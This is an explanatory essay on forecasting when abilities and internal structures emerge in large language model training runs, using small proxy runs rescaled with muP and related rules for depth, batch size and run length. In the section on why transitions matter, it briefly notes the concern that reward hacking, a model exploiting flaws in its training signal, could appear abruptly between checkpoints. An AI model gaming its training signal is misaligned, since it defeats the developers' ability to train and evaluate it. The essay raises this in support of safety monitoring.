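# Forecasting transitions in large training runs from small proxy runs

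## What would it take to forecast a large run's transitions from a small one?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Sometimes the network gains an ability, or its internal workings reorganise, within a short part of the run. One way to forecast these changes would be to first train a small, cheap model with settings matched to those of the large one, then use the timing of the small model's changes to predict the timing of the large model's.

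### Training and transitions

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the network processes an enormous body of text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions. A network that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3.

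The optimizer is an algorithm that lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment is an optimizer step, and the learning rate sets its size. Batch size is the number of passages in each step, and context length is the number of tokens in each passage, so a step uses batch size × context length tokens.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that pass along a list of numbers for each token. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of that list. Each layer has several attention heads, units that determine which earlier tokens affect how the model processes the current one. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights, so two runs that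 differ only in seed produce different networks.

A transition is a change in a model's behaviour or internal structure that takes up a small part of training; the stretch between two transitions is a stage. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic that followed 34 transformers through training, described the best-known case. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model early in training predicts words that are common in general. Later it predicts "sat", because an attention head called an induction head finds the earlier "cat" and promotes the word that followed it. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a narrow window early in training, during which the models also abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. This change appeared as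 a small bump in the ordinary loss curve.

Most transitions are hard to see in the average loss. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest a likely reason: a model may acquire many separate skills, each abruptly but at different times, so the average loss still falls smoothly. Recording transitions therefore requires a separate measurement for each skill or structure of interest, repeated across checkpoints. A score that counts only fully correct answers can jump while the probability of the right answer rises steadily, which probably explains some reported transitions. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for those cases, but they also cite sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal structure, which it does not explain.

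Safety researchers care about transitions because testing one checkpoint gives weak evidence about the next if an ability can appear in between. Olsson and colleagues worried that dangerous behaviour could emerge abruptly, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training signal instead of doing the intended task. Developers also care because every measurement of a large model takes computing time, and tracking many skills closely multiplies that time.

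### The proposal

To forecast the transitions in a large, expensive training run (the full run), a developer first trains a smaller, cheaper one (the proxy run), with settings rescaled by rule to suit its size. The developer saves many checkpoints of the proxy, which takes little storage because the model is small, and tests them to find when each transition occurred. The developer then converts each of these dates into a prediction for the full run, and measures the full run often near the predicted dates and seldom elsewhere. In the boldest version, the developer doesn't measure the full run at all.

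A wrong forecast does much more harm if nobody measures the full run, because nobody finds out that it was wrong. If the developer still takes sparse measurements, a transition that comes at an unexpected time will usually show up at the next one, though late.

Developers already use small models to choose learning rates for large runs, and *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) proposes comparing training datasets on a small model before training a large one. This comparison only requires that a change which helps the small model usually helps the large one. Predicting when a transition will happen inside the network is harder. The closest precedent that Barez and colleagues describe is work by Biderman and others in 2023, who used smaller trained models and partly trained copies of a large model to try to predict which passages the large model would memorise.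 Barez and colleagues judge that predicting safety-relevant abilities in advance is still underdeveloped, and they note that nearly all demonstrations of early-warning signs come from analysing finished runs.

### Whether, in what order, and when

A proxy can support three claims about the full run: that a transition will happen, that several transitions will happen in a certain order, and that a transition will happen at a certain time. Predicting when several transitions will happen also predicts their order, and predicting their order assumes that they will happen. The reverse is not true, and a proxy can predict the order well even when its predicted times are useless.

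A small run can show the order in which transitions will occur in a larger one without showing when, or whether, they will occur. In the single-author preprint *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trained transformers of 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters on the same toy arithmetic puzzles, graded by difficulty, with the same settings, and recorded when each began to solve cases it had not trained on. Harder versions took longer at every model size, but the timing changed with size. On the easiest version, the median onset was 700 passes through the training data in the smallest model, 900 in the middle one and 2,300 in the largest. On a version of medium difficulty, 7 of 12 runs succeeded at the smallest size, 2 of 12 at the middle size and none at the largest.

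A forecast based only on the smallest model would have got the order of the transitions right, their timing wrong by a factor of three, and the medium-difficulty puzzle entirely wrong. Ootani did not rescale the settings by width in the main experiment, which is an obvious possible cause, but the largest model still failed with lower learning rates and a run three times as long. The order was also measured across separate runs on different puzzles, which is slightly different from the order of events within one run.

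Claims about timing also need a margin of error. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, another single-author preprint on small models, Howe (2026) argues that earlier work on warning signs never scored a forecast properly. Howe requires a forecast to define the event beforehand, give an arrival time with an interval, and be tested on runs where the ability never appears, so that false alarms can be counted. For a proxy, a false alarm is a transition that appears only in the proxy, and a miss is one that appears only in the full run. Misses are worse for safety. Biderman and colleagues reached the same view about memorisation, because a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a miss results in a large model that leaks the passage.

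A forecast's margin of error can't be smaller than the variation that chance causes between runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds, and the models learned to copy repeated sequences anywhere between step 5,650 and step 7,400. The timing of a transition in a single proxy is one sample from a spread like this, and so is its timing in the full run.

### Four time axes

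To predict when a transition will occur in a large run from when it occurred in a small one, the developer has to choose a time axis for comparing them. The options are optimizer steps, tokens seen, fraction of training completed, and loss reached. This choice can determine whether the forecast is accurate, though it hardly matters when studying a single model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for instance, looks for transitions in a 3.6-million-parameter model and counts raw training steps.

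As a hypothetical example, a proxy run trains on 100 billion tokens at 1 million tokens per step (500 passages of 2,000 tokens each). The full run trains on 10 trillion tokens at 8 million tokens per step (4,000 passages of the same length). The same transition happens in both runs after exactly 2 billion tokens.

| Time axis | Transition in the proxy run | Transition in the full run |
|---|---|---|
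| Tokens seen | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Optimizer steps | 2,000 | 250 |
| Fraction of training completed | 2% | 0.02% |
| Loss reached | 4.0 | 3.7 |

A developer who carried over the fraction would expect the transition at 200 billion tokens, a hundred times too late, and one who carried over the step count would expect it at 16 billion, eight times too late. Matching on loss would put the transition too early, because a larger model generally reaches a loss of 4.0 before it has seen 2 billion tokens. Real checkpoints can have a similar problem. OLMo, a family of open models, has checkpoints every 1,000 steps, and by the first one the model had already seen 4 billion tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) did not use OLMo in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* because its induction heads had probably formed by then.

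Experiments so far disagree on which axis is right for real transitions. Howe found that induction heads formed at about 2.1 billion tokens in five models from Pythia, an open family with public checkpoints, ranging from 70 million to 410 million parameters. But the Pythia models share one batch size, one context length and one total number of tokens, so steps, tokens and fraction of training are proportional, and the result fits all three equally well. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size, larger batches brought induction heads earlier in steps and later in tokens, so neither count was constant. Other changes in Pythia do not line up across model sizes on any of these axes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks which kinds of training text contribute most to learning, and reports that several shifts came in the middle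 of training for the larger models and later for the smaller ones.

The fraction axis has good support for the loss curve as a whole. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of roughly 10 million to 80 million parameters on generated images and chess games, giving larger models more tokens in the proportion that makes the best use of compute. They rescaled each curve so that compute and reducible loss (the part that more training or a bigger model could still remove) both equalled one at the end of the run. The rescaled curves lay on top of one another, which is known as loss-curve collapse. They did not track transitions. A transition tied to a fixed number of tokens, like the invented one, would fall at a different point on the shared curve for each model size.

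For some abilities, pretraining loss seems to predict when a transition will happen better than the number of training tokens does. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on exam questions and mathematical word problems. All three sizes did no better than random guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and improved from there. Du and colleagues held the data, tokenization and architecture fixed, which matters because a loss of 2.2 on one mixture of text is not equivalent to 2.2 on another. A proxy too small to reach the threshold would never show the ability. If models of different sizes learn at different speeds, the same transition also can't happen at both the same loss and the same token count in all of them. In *Decomposing Prediction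 Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), which compares four sizes of transformer on synthetic sequences, the larger models' loss fell earlier in training.

### Settings, trajectories and transitions

The proposal assumes that settings transfer from the proxy to the full run, that the two runs' trajectories agree, and that their transitions agree. It is easy to treat evidence for one of these assumptions as evidence for another.

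Settings transfer if the learning rate and similar choices that work best for the small model, rescaled by rule, also work best for the large one. The standard method uses maximal update parametrization, or muP, which scales starting weights and learning rates with width so that the network learns features at the same rate at every width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports using muP to tune a 40-million-parameter model, then training a 6.7-billion-parameter model with the same settings and beating the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning used 7% as much compute as pretraining. This is strong evidence, but only about the best settings and the training loss they produce. Wider models did better throughout training in the same experiments, so the loss curves of a narrow model and a wide one may differ even with shared settings.

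Trajectories agree if the two models have similar losses and make similar predictions at corresponding times. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this under muP in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. On an easy image task, sufficiently wide networks matched throughout training, even in their predictions on individual test images. On language, the networks matched early in training and then diverged, with narrower models falling behind sooner. Staying close for a single pass through a modest text collection required a width of about 4,000. A narrow proxy therefore matches the start of a full run better than its end.

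Transitions agree if the same change occurs in both runs at corresponding times. Matching loss curves do not guarantee this, because the loss is an average over tokens. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, the average falls by only 0.002, so two runs could have loss curves that look identical even if only one had learned the skill. Transitions can also agree when loss curves differ. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size made no significant difference to when induction heads formed, although models of different sizes have different loss curves. Vyas and colleagues suggested that the emergence of induction heads might stay consistent across large widths, but this was a conjecture based on the agreement of other internal features.

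The only direct way to check whether a small run's transitions match a large run's is to measure the same transition, with the same test, at checkpoints of both models. Few developers publish enough early checkpoints for outsiders to do this. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes how scale affects the formation of internal structure as under-explored. The most direct evidence comes from models of at most about 12 billion parameters, the size of the largest Pythia model, although Du and colleagues report test scores for models of up to 32 billion. Any claim that transitions in frontier runs match those in small runs is an extrapolation from these sizes.

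## What does muP keep the same as a network gets wider?

If a narrow network and a wide one start from weights of sensible size and train with the same learning rate, each step changes the wide one more. muP corrects for this by rescaling the starting weights and learning rates with width. This keeps the best learning rate nearly constant across widths and makes whole training runs more similar. Forecasting transitions depends on that similarity, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence for the stable learning rate and mostly concerns early training.

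### Why the learning rate falls as 1/n

A hidden layer of width n turns a list of n numbers, called activations, into a new list of n numbers. Each new number is a sum of n products, each a weight times an activation. For training to proceed similarly at every width, these sums should start at the same typical size, and one optimizer step should change them by the same amount.

The size of a sum depends on whether its terms cancel. If n terms are random with an average of zero, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically grows as √n. If the terms tend to share a sign, the sum grows as n. With 10,000 terms of size 1, the sum is about 100 in the first case and about 10,000 in the second.

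Starting weights are random and unrelated to the activations, so their products largely cancel when summed. Starting weights with a typical size of 1/√n therefore give sums of about 1 at every width n, and standard initialisation already uses this size.

Updates to the weights don't cancel in the same way, because training adjusts each weight according to the activation it multiplies, so the n adjustments tend to push the sum in one direction. Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides each weight's gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with that weight) by a running measure of the gradient's recent size. Each weight then moves by roughly the learning rate η per step, however small its gradient, and the n adjustments change the sum by about n × η. To keep that change constant as the network widens, η has to fall as 1/n. Plain gradient descent doesn't need this correction for hidden weights,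 because under muP their gradients already shrink as 1/n. The Adam rule comes from *Tensor Programs V*, which extended earlier work on plain gradient descent.

Input weights are a table with one row of n numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. The network looks up the row for each token it reads. This lookup doesn't sum over n, and Adam changes each number by about η at any width, so the learning rate stays the same.

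Output weights turn the final activations into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. Each logit is a sum of n products, so the learning rate again falls as 1/n. The starting weights also have to be smaller, with size 1/n instead of 1/√n. Training raises the correct token's logit partly by shifting each final activation in the direction that increases the logit, so the n gains add up. The total gain from one step would grow as √n with output weights of size 1/√n, but it is the same at every width with weights of size 1/n.

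muP also changes how attention scores are scaled. An attention head uses a query from the current token and a key from an earlier one, each a list of d numbers, to set how much the current token draws on the earlier one. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Transformers normally divide this sum by √d, which keeps its typical size the same as d grows if queries and keys are unrelated, as they are before training. Training makes them related, so the sum grows in proportion to d, and muP divides by d instead.

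| Quantity | Standard parametrization | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size of embeddings | 1 | 1 |
| Starting size of hidden weights | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Starting size of output weights | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Adam learning rate, embeddings and biases | η | η |
| Adam learning rate, hidden weights | η | η/n |
| Adam learning rate, output weights | η | η/n |
| Divisor of attention scores | √d | d |

Published versions of this table look different because some changes of scale cancel out. *u-μP* (Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives output weights a starting size of 1 and a constant learning rate, then multiplies the layer's result by 1/n. Under Adam, this trains exactly as the table's version does.

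### A transfer from width 256 to width 4,096

muP determines how each setting changes with width. The developer chooses a base width, at which muP and the standard parametrization coincide, and finds good values there by tuning.

Suppose a developer tunes a model of width 256 with four attention heads of dimension 64 and finds that the best Adam learning rate is 0.001. The full model is 16 times as wide, with four heads of dimension 1,024.

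| Setting | Proxy, width 256 | Full run, muP | Full run, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size, hidden weights | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Starting size, output weights | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 0.0156 |
| Learning rate, embeddings | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate, hidden and output weights | 0.001 | 0.0000625 | 0.001 |
| Divisor of attention scores | 8 | 128 | 32 |

In the proxy, 256 weight changes of 0.001 can shift a sum by up to about 0.26. In the full run under muP, each change is only 0.0000625, so 4,096 of them can also shift the sum by up to about 0.26. Under the standard parametrization, each change would still be 0.001, and 4,096 of them could shift the sum by up to about 4.1.

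*Tensor Programs V* made a jump of this size in its largest test, from a proxy of width 256 to a GPT-3 model of width 4,096. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The settings may not account for the whole gain, because the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the muP model trained at higher numerical precision after repeated failures at the lower one. A smaller test on translation gave a clearer comparison. Settings tuned on a model a quarter as wide gave a median score of 35.33 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 35.00 from tuning the full model directly with the same compute. Copying settings across without muP caused training to diverge.

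At least one of the rules is in doubt. Blake and colleagues found that the best learning rate for embeddings changed with width, and that transfer improved when they scaled it as 1/√n. In the example above, that would cut the embedding learning rate at width 4,096 from 0.001 to 0.00025. They offer no theoretical justification. The rules also depend on the optimizer, so a proxy should use the same one as the full run. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) lists versions for several other optimizers, including Muon.

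Frontier developers may already use muP. Blake and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists *Tensor Programs V* in its references without citing it in the text, and that xAI's Grok code contains multipliers resembling muP's. But the most direct evidence about transitions comes from models with at most about 12 billion parameters, so applying it to frontier runs means extrapolating, even if those runs follow muP exactly.

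### How training drifts under the standard parametrization

Under the standard parametrization, one learning rate applies to every weight. *Tensor Programs V* found that in transformers trained this way, logits and attention scores changed more in wider models over the first few Adam steps, while embeddings changed by the same amount at every width. A lower learning rate reduces the changes in logits and attention scores, but it leaves the embeddings of a wide model barely trained.

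Here the relative learning speeds of different parts of the network change with width, so rescaling the time axis would not correct the difference as it would for a uniform speed-up. Two transitions that depend on different parts could even swap order.

The best learning rate also changes with width. For a simple image classifier in the same study, it shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, and the narrowest model's best value made the widest one perform very badly or diverge. Vyas and colleagues trained transformers of several widths under the standard parametrization with the same learning rate, and the widest model's loss did not fall at all. In their image models, the loss spiked at different times and by different amounts depending on width, so the timing of a sudden event in the narrow model did not predict when a similar event would happen in the wide one.

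A developer can check for drift by comparing the average size of activations at several widths. *Extending μP* (2026) reports that these averages kept growing with width under the standard parametrization, while under muP they rose at first and then levelled off, so a proxy can be too narrow for the rules to work. In that study, the best learning rate was already stable at width 128 for a Llama 2 model, but not for the smaller nanoGPT model. *Tensor Programs V* suggests a minimum width of about 256.

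### The best learning rate settles before the network does

A proxy used for tuning only has to share the full model's best settings. It should not behave like the full model in every respect, since nobody would then need to train the full model. *Tensor Programs V* treats it as a puzzle that the best learning rate settles to a fixed value at modest widths, while the function the trained network computes keeps changing until much greater widths. The theory doesn't explain why the learning rate settles so much sooner.

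Successful tuning from width 256 to 4,096 is therefore weak evidence that transitions will match. The same paper trained four-layer GPT-3-style models at widths from 256 to 32,768 with identical settings. The wider models matched or beat the narrower ones at almost every point in training, but each width had only one seed.

Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gives the first proof that the best learning rate converges as width grows. The proof covers a simplified network of purely linear layers, trained by gradient descent on a fixed dataset, with the first and last layers frozen. The loss after any number of steps is a polynomial in the learning rate. As the network widens, the polynomial's coefficients converge to fixed values, so the learning rate with the lowest loss converges too, provided there is only one such rate in the limit. It converges to a value above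 zero under muP, but shrinks towards zero under the standard parametrization.

The proof also shows that the loss converges at each step as width grows, so it applies to training trajectories as well as settings. It doesn't establish how wide a network must be to come close to the limit. After one step, the best learning rate approaches its limit at least as fast as 1/√n, but Hayou derives no rate for later steps. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear networks, Adam or transformers, though experiments with the first two showed the same stability. In those experiments, the range of nearly optimal learning rates also widened as training went on, so two networks can share a good learning rate without being much alike.

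One episode in *Tensor Programs V* comes closer to forecasting an event. Some transformers of width 8,192 diverged in the middle of training. The researchers converted the settings back to a model of width 256, which also diverged, and traced the cause to runaway attention scores. They later confirmed this cause in the wide model. In a separate project, a model with 100 million parameters reproduced the repeated failures of one with 6 billion. Both cases show a small model reproducing a sudden change in a large one, but they don't show whether it can predict the step at which the change happens. Developers also knew about each failure before they looked for it in the small model.

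### Loss curves, predictions and internal structure at different widths

Vyas and colleagues asked in 2023 whether networks of practical width already behave like infinitely wide ones. They trained image classifiers and transformers under muP at a range of widths. In most experiments each example appeared only once, as in most pretraining. They counted a quantity as consistent if its values fell within a small interval beyond some width. To test this, they checked whether the gap between successive widths kept shrinking and whether narrow networks approached the widest one.

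The width at which loss curves nearly agreed depended on the task:

| Training data | Model | Length of training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M, 5 million small images | Image classifier | One pass | About 128 |
| ImageNet, about 1 million photographs | Image classifier | Four passes, with images randomly altered | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | Four-layer transformer | One pass | About 4,000 |

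Narrow networks fell behind later in training on ImageNet as well as on text, and so did narrow GPT-2-style models trained on C4, a collection of web text. The C4 runs lasted 2.5 billion tokens, slightly past the roughly 2.1 billion at which Howe saw induction heads form in Pythia. That is only the start of a normal pretraining run, but the curves for different widths had already separated by the end of the C4 runs.

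Vyas and colleagues also compared individual predictions, tracking the logit each network gave the right answer on a single test image or hidden word. The widest networks gave similar values throughout training. Across many test points, the typical distance from the widest network's logits shrank steadily as width increased. This is much stronger evidence than agreement in average loss, because networks that make different mistakes can still have the same average loss.

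Attention matrices, which record how much each token attends to every other, also became nearly identical as transformers got wider, as did the distributions of activations. Most of these comparisons were made before and after training, so they show that wide models end up with similar attention patterns, but not when each pattern formed, which we would need to know to forecast transitions.

The study did track sharpness during training. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction, and it limits how large the learning rate can be before steps overshoot. In CIFAR-5M classifiers, sharpness rose and then fluctuated around a final level, consistently across widths. Early in training, even the random jumps in loss caused by small batches and high learning rates matched across widths. The researchers did not report the same test for language models.

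Later work has repeated parts of this. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) trained transformers on 100 million tokens of web text and found that loss curves were consistent across widths at a fixed base learning rate, and that wider models always did better. These runs were a twenty-fifth as long as the C4 runs. The paper also found that, at realistic widths, optimizers that transform whole weight matrices depart further from the infinite-width theory than those that adjust each weight separately, such as Adam. Splitting the matrices into blocks and normalising the updates reduced the gap. A developer whose full run uses a whole-matrix optimizer can't assume that results from Adam apply.

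### Why narrow networks fall behind

Vyas and colleagues split the performance gap between narrow and infinitely wide networks into variance and bias. Variance comes from the random starting weights. To measure it, they trained several networks with different seeds on the same data in the same order, averaged their outputs, and calculated how much this average improved on a typical single network. The variance shrinks in proportion to 1/width. Bias is the remaining gap between the averaged narrow networks and an infinitely wide one.

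At narrow widths, bias was much larger than variance, and a single wide network beat an average of many narrow ones. The bias was larger on harder tasks. Training the proxy with ten seeds and averaging the transition dates would reduce the error due to chance, but if the dates have a bias like the one in the loss, only a wider proxy will remove it.

The probable cause of the bias suggests that a narrow proxy would tend to reach its transitions late. A task can be split into components that a network learns at different speeds. In a simplified model, Vyas and colleagues found that width hardly changed these speeds, but that narrow networks had more of the task in the slow components. They measured the same pattern in trained CIFAR-5M classifiers. The delay is inferred from loss and from image models, and Vyas and colleagues did not date any transitions in language models.

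The loss gap is fairly predictable. Late in training, the loss on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 very closely followed the formula C × N^(−β) + D, where N is width and C, β and D are fitted numbers. So a developer could fit the formula to a few narrow models and estimate the loss of a wider one. Theory based on small corrections to the infinite-width limit predicts β = 1 for every task, but the measured values varied by task and differed significantly from 1, so the developer would have to fit β for each task.

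The agreement also weakens when training reuses data. With many passes over 200,000 images, training losses did not converge even at the largest widths tested, and both bias and variance persisted. This could affect pretraining runs that repeat much of their text, though the experiment used only images.

### More heads or bigger heads

In these experiments, Vyas and colleagues kept the number of attention heads fixed, so wider models had bigger heads. Developers of large models usually add more heads of about the same size, and the infinite-width argument works differently in that case.

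If the number of heads stays fixed as the model widens, each attention score averages over more products. The randomness of the starting weights then matters less, and the attention patterns of different seeds become more similar. All the heads in a layer start from the same random distribution, so if this randomness stopped mattering entirely, they would all learn the same pattern. Heads in real models specialise, for example as induction heads, so the randomness must still matter at practical widths.

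If heads stay at dimension 64 and their number grows from 4 to 64 as width goes from 256 to 4,096, each attention score is still a sum of 64 products, so its randomness doesn't fade with width. The averaging happens across heads instead, so the mix of behaviours in a layer, such as the share of heads that copy earlier text, could settle. The pattern of any one head would still depend on the seed, so the finding that attention matrices become nearly identical does not carry over directly. In the worked example, muP's divisor for attention scores would stay at 8 instead of rising to 128.

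*Tensor Programs V* includes the number of heads among the dimensions that can grow under muP, and finds that the best settings transfer whether a model is widened with more heads, bigger heads or both. This supports tuning on a proxy that has either fewer or smaller heads than the large model. It doesn't show that transitions happen at the same point in training, and adding heads also gives a behaviour more chances to appear.

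### A constant that muP leaves free

Two runs can both follow muP and still reach the same transition at different times. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) showed this by dividing the network's output by a constant, γ, and varying γ from 0.00001 to 100,000 in image classifiers trained with plain gradient descent. Under muP, γ rather than width controls how strongly training changes the network's internal features.

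At small γ the internal features barely moved. At large γ the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, sometimes in several stages. During the flat period, runs with different large values of γ followed very similar curves when Atanasov and colleagues measured time as η × steps / γ, so doubling γ at the same learning rate doubles the number of steps before the drop. A proxy with the wrong γ could therefore predict the transition and its shape correctly but be far off on when it happens.

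Developers could cause this mismatch by accident if they give the two runs different base widths. With a base width of 256 for the proxy and 4,096 for the full run, each model follows the standard parametrization at its own width, and the two are no better matched than they would be without muP. Both runs need the same base width. *Extending μP* sets it to 1 for every model, which also removes a setting to tune.

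### The part of training that the theory covers

The infinite-width argument holds the number of training steps fixed while the network gets wider. *Tensor Programs V* assumes in its derivation that width is much larger than training time, though its rules still work far outside that condition. Vyas and colleagues say they make no claim about runs that get longer as networks get wider. Full runs are usually wider and longer than their proxies. They often differ in depth and weight decay too, and width rules alone don't guarantee transfer across those differences.

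Qiu and colleagues found that as models grow in both size and training time, their loss curves coincide once each is rescaled by its own final compute and loss. With a decaying learning rate, the rescaled curves differed less between model sizes than between seeds of a single model. The match broke down when the researchers scaled the settings badly, so it is a useful test of whether a proxy and a full run have compatible settings. But it doesn't extend the agreement that Vyas and colleagues found to later training, because models whose rescaled curves coincide can have quite different losses at the same step.

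The theory best supports forecasts of transitions early in training, in runs that differ only in width and see the same batches of data. The optimizer step is the natural time axis for these runs. The theory supports forecasts further into training when the proxy is wider, but it covers a shorter period for language than for simple image tasks.

A developer can estimate when a proxy's loss stops matching the full run's by training a second proxy, perhaps twice as wide, and finding the step at which the two loss curves separate. Before that step, the timing of a transition in the proxy is a reasonable forecast for the full run, though a rare skill can still differ between runs whose average losses agree. After it, transitions probably happen later in the narrow proxy than in the full run, and neither the theory nor these experiments establish how many steps later.

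## What else must match between the small run and the large one?

Besides being wider, a full run usually has more layers, larger batches and far more text than its proxy. Researchers have proposed rules for rescaling the settings for each of these differences, but their tests mostly check whether the best learning rate carries over or how low the final loss gets.

### Depth

Each transformer layer has two blocks, one for attention and one that processes each token separately. Each block adds a change to the token's list of numbers. In a model with L blocks, these changes add up much as the products in a wide layer do. Without a correction, their sum grows as √L at the start of training, and the amount one optimizer step changes it grows as L, so one step changes a network four times as deep about four times as much.

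Two rules keep the total change per training step from growing with depth by multiplying each block's output by a factthat shrinks as the number of blocks, L, increases. Depth-muP uses 1/√L and also multiplies the learning rate of hidden weights by 1/√L. CompleteP uses 1/L and leaves the learning rate alone. Under both rules, a step changes each block's contribution by about 1/L, so the total across all L blocks is about the same at every depth.

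Depth-muP and CompleteP treat a smaller effect differently. A transformer block applies at least two weight matrices in a row, and each training step changes both, so the two changes also have a joint effect. Over the whole network, this effect stays constant with depth L under CompleteP but shrinks as 1/√L under Depth-muP, which halves it in a network four times as deep. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* concludes that Depth-muP suits blocks with a single matrix and CompleteP suits transformers. In its tests on GPT-2-style models, CompleteP-style rules transferred reliably, while Depth-muP-style rules often failed.

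In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that the best learning rate transferred across depth with either factor, and that 1/√L gave a slightly lower loss in their largest model. The researchers who introduced CompleteP, however, had reported poor transfer with 1/√L. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that CompleteP's public code sets one optimizer constant differently from CompleteP's own recommendation, which may or may not explain the disagreement.

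*Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a third rule, which scales the learning rate as depth^(−3/2), so a network four times as deep gets one-eighth the learning rate. The rule was derived from the first step of plain gradient descent, under a different scheme for starting weights, so it isn't directly comparable with rules for AdamW.

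Some researchers avoid the problem by keeping depth fixed. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) calls depth scaling "highly unstable" for muP transfer and changes only width. *A Large-Scale Exploration of μ-Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) doesn't vary depth either, because Depth-muP assumes one matrix per block.

A developer forecasting transitions can often shrink only the proxy's width and keep every layer. The number of parameters grows with the square of width but only in proportion to depth, so a proxy an eighth as wide as the large model has about 1/64 of the parameters. Keeping every layer also matters because a circuit that spans several layers can't form in a model with too few of them, and no scaling rule can fix that. Induction heads, for example, need at least two layers.

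### Batch size

When batches are small, the gradient of a single weight is mostly noise. Averaging over more tokens shrinks that noise as 1/√B, where B is the batch size in tokens. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which here is mostly the size of the noise, so each step makes about twice as much progress with a batch four times as large. But the run takes only a quarter as many steps to get through the same text, so progress per token halves unless the learning rate is doubled.

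The rule is therefore to scale the learning rate as √B. This also keeps the random wandering of the weights constant. At four times the batch size, the run takes a quarter as many steps, each twice as long, and the random part of those steps typically travels the same distance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended the rule to weight decay, which also scales as √B in PyTorch's version of AdamW. In the original version, which doesn't multiply the decay by the learning rate, weight decay scales as B. In their tests, the best learning rate and weight decay carried over between batch sizes only with these rules. They expect the rule to break down for very large batches, when steps become too coarse.

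Lingle's older result probably doesn't show that the rule for adjusting the learning rate to batch size is unnecessary. He found the same best learning rate with batches four times larger and four times smaller than usual, but he tested learning rates a factor of four apart. The rule predicts a shift of only a factor of two, which such a coarse search could easily miss.

By the same argument, changing the batch size without changing the learning rate should move a transition. A batch four times as large would need half as many steps and twice as many tokens to make the same progress. Aoyama and colleagues found a shift in the same direction for induction heads, which formed earlier in steps and later in tokens with larger batches. The square-root rule is meant to make runs agree when time is measured in tokens. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested it on final loss, so it is only a plausible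 way to keep transitions at the same token count.

### Run length

Longer runs work best with a lower peak learning rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained the same models for different numbers of steps at a fixed batch size, and the best peak fell roughly as 1/√(run length). They cite earlier work by others that found exponents between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size (0.5 is the square root). Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted an exponent of 0.35 for runs that hold the learning rate constant after a warm-up. For a run 100 times as long, an exponent of 0.5 lowers the best learning rate by a factor of 10, and 0.35 lowers it by a factor of about 5.

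The likely reason is that a lower learning rate averages out more of the noise in the gradients, and a longer run has enough steps to train well at that lower rate. In support of this, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate hardly changed when they trained on more data by increasing the batch size, which also reduces noise, and kept the number of steps fixed.

This rule complicates forecasts because the best settings for each run make the two runs progress at different rates per token. Suppose a proxy sees 10 billion tokens and a full run sees 1 trillion at the same batch size, so the full run's learning rate is a tenth of the proxy's. Suppose also that a transition happens once the weights have moved a certain distance in a useful direction, and that the proxy reaches this point at 1 billion tokens.

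| | Tokens seen at the transition | Fraction of training |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy run | 1 billion | 10% |
| Full run | 10 billion | 1% |
| Forecast for the full run by tokens | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| Forecast for the full run by fraction | 100 billion | 10% |

One forecast is ten times too early and the other ten times too late. Real transitions probably won't follow this rule exactly, and warm-up complicates it, but it shows how good tuning can make both of the obvious time axes wrong.

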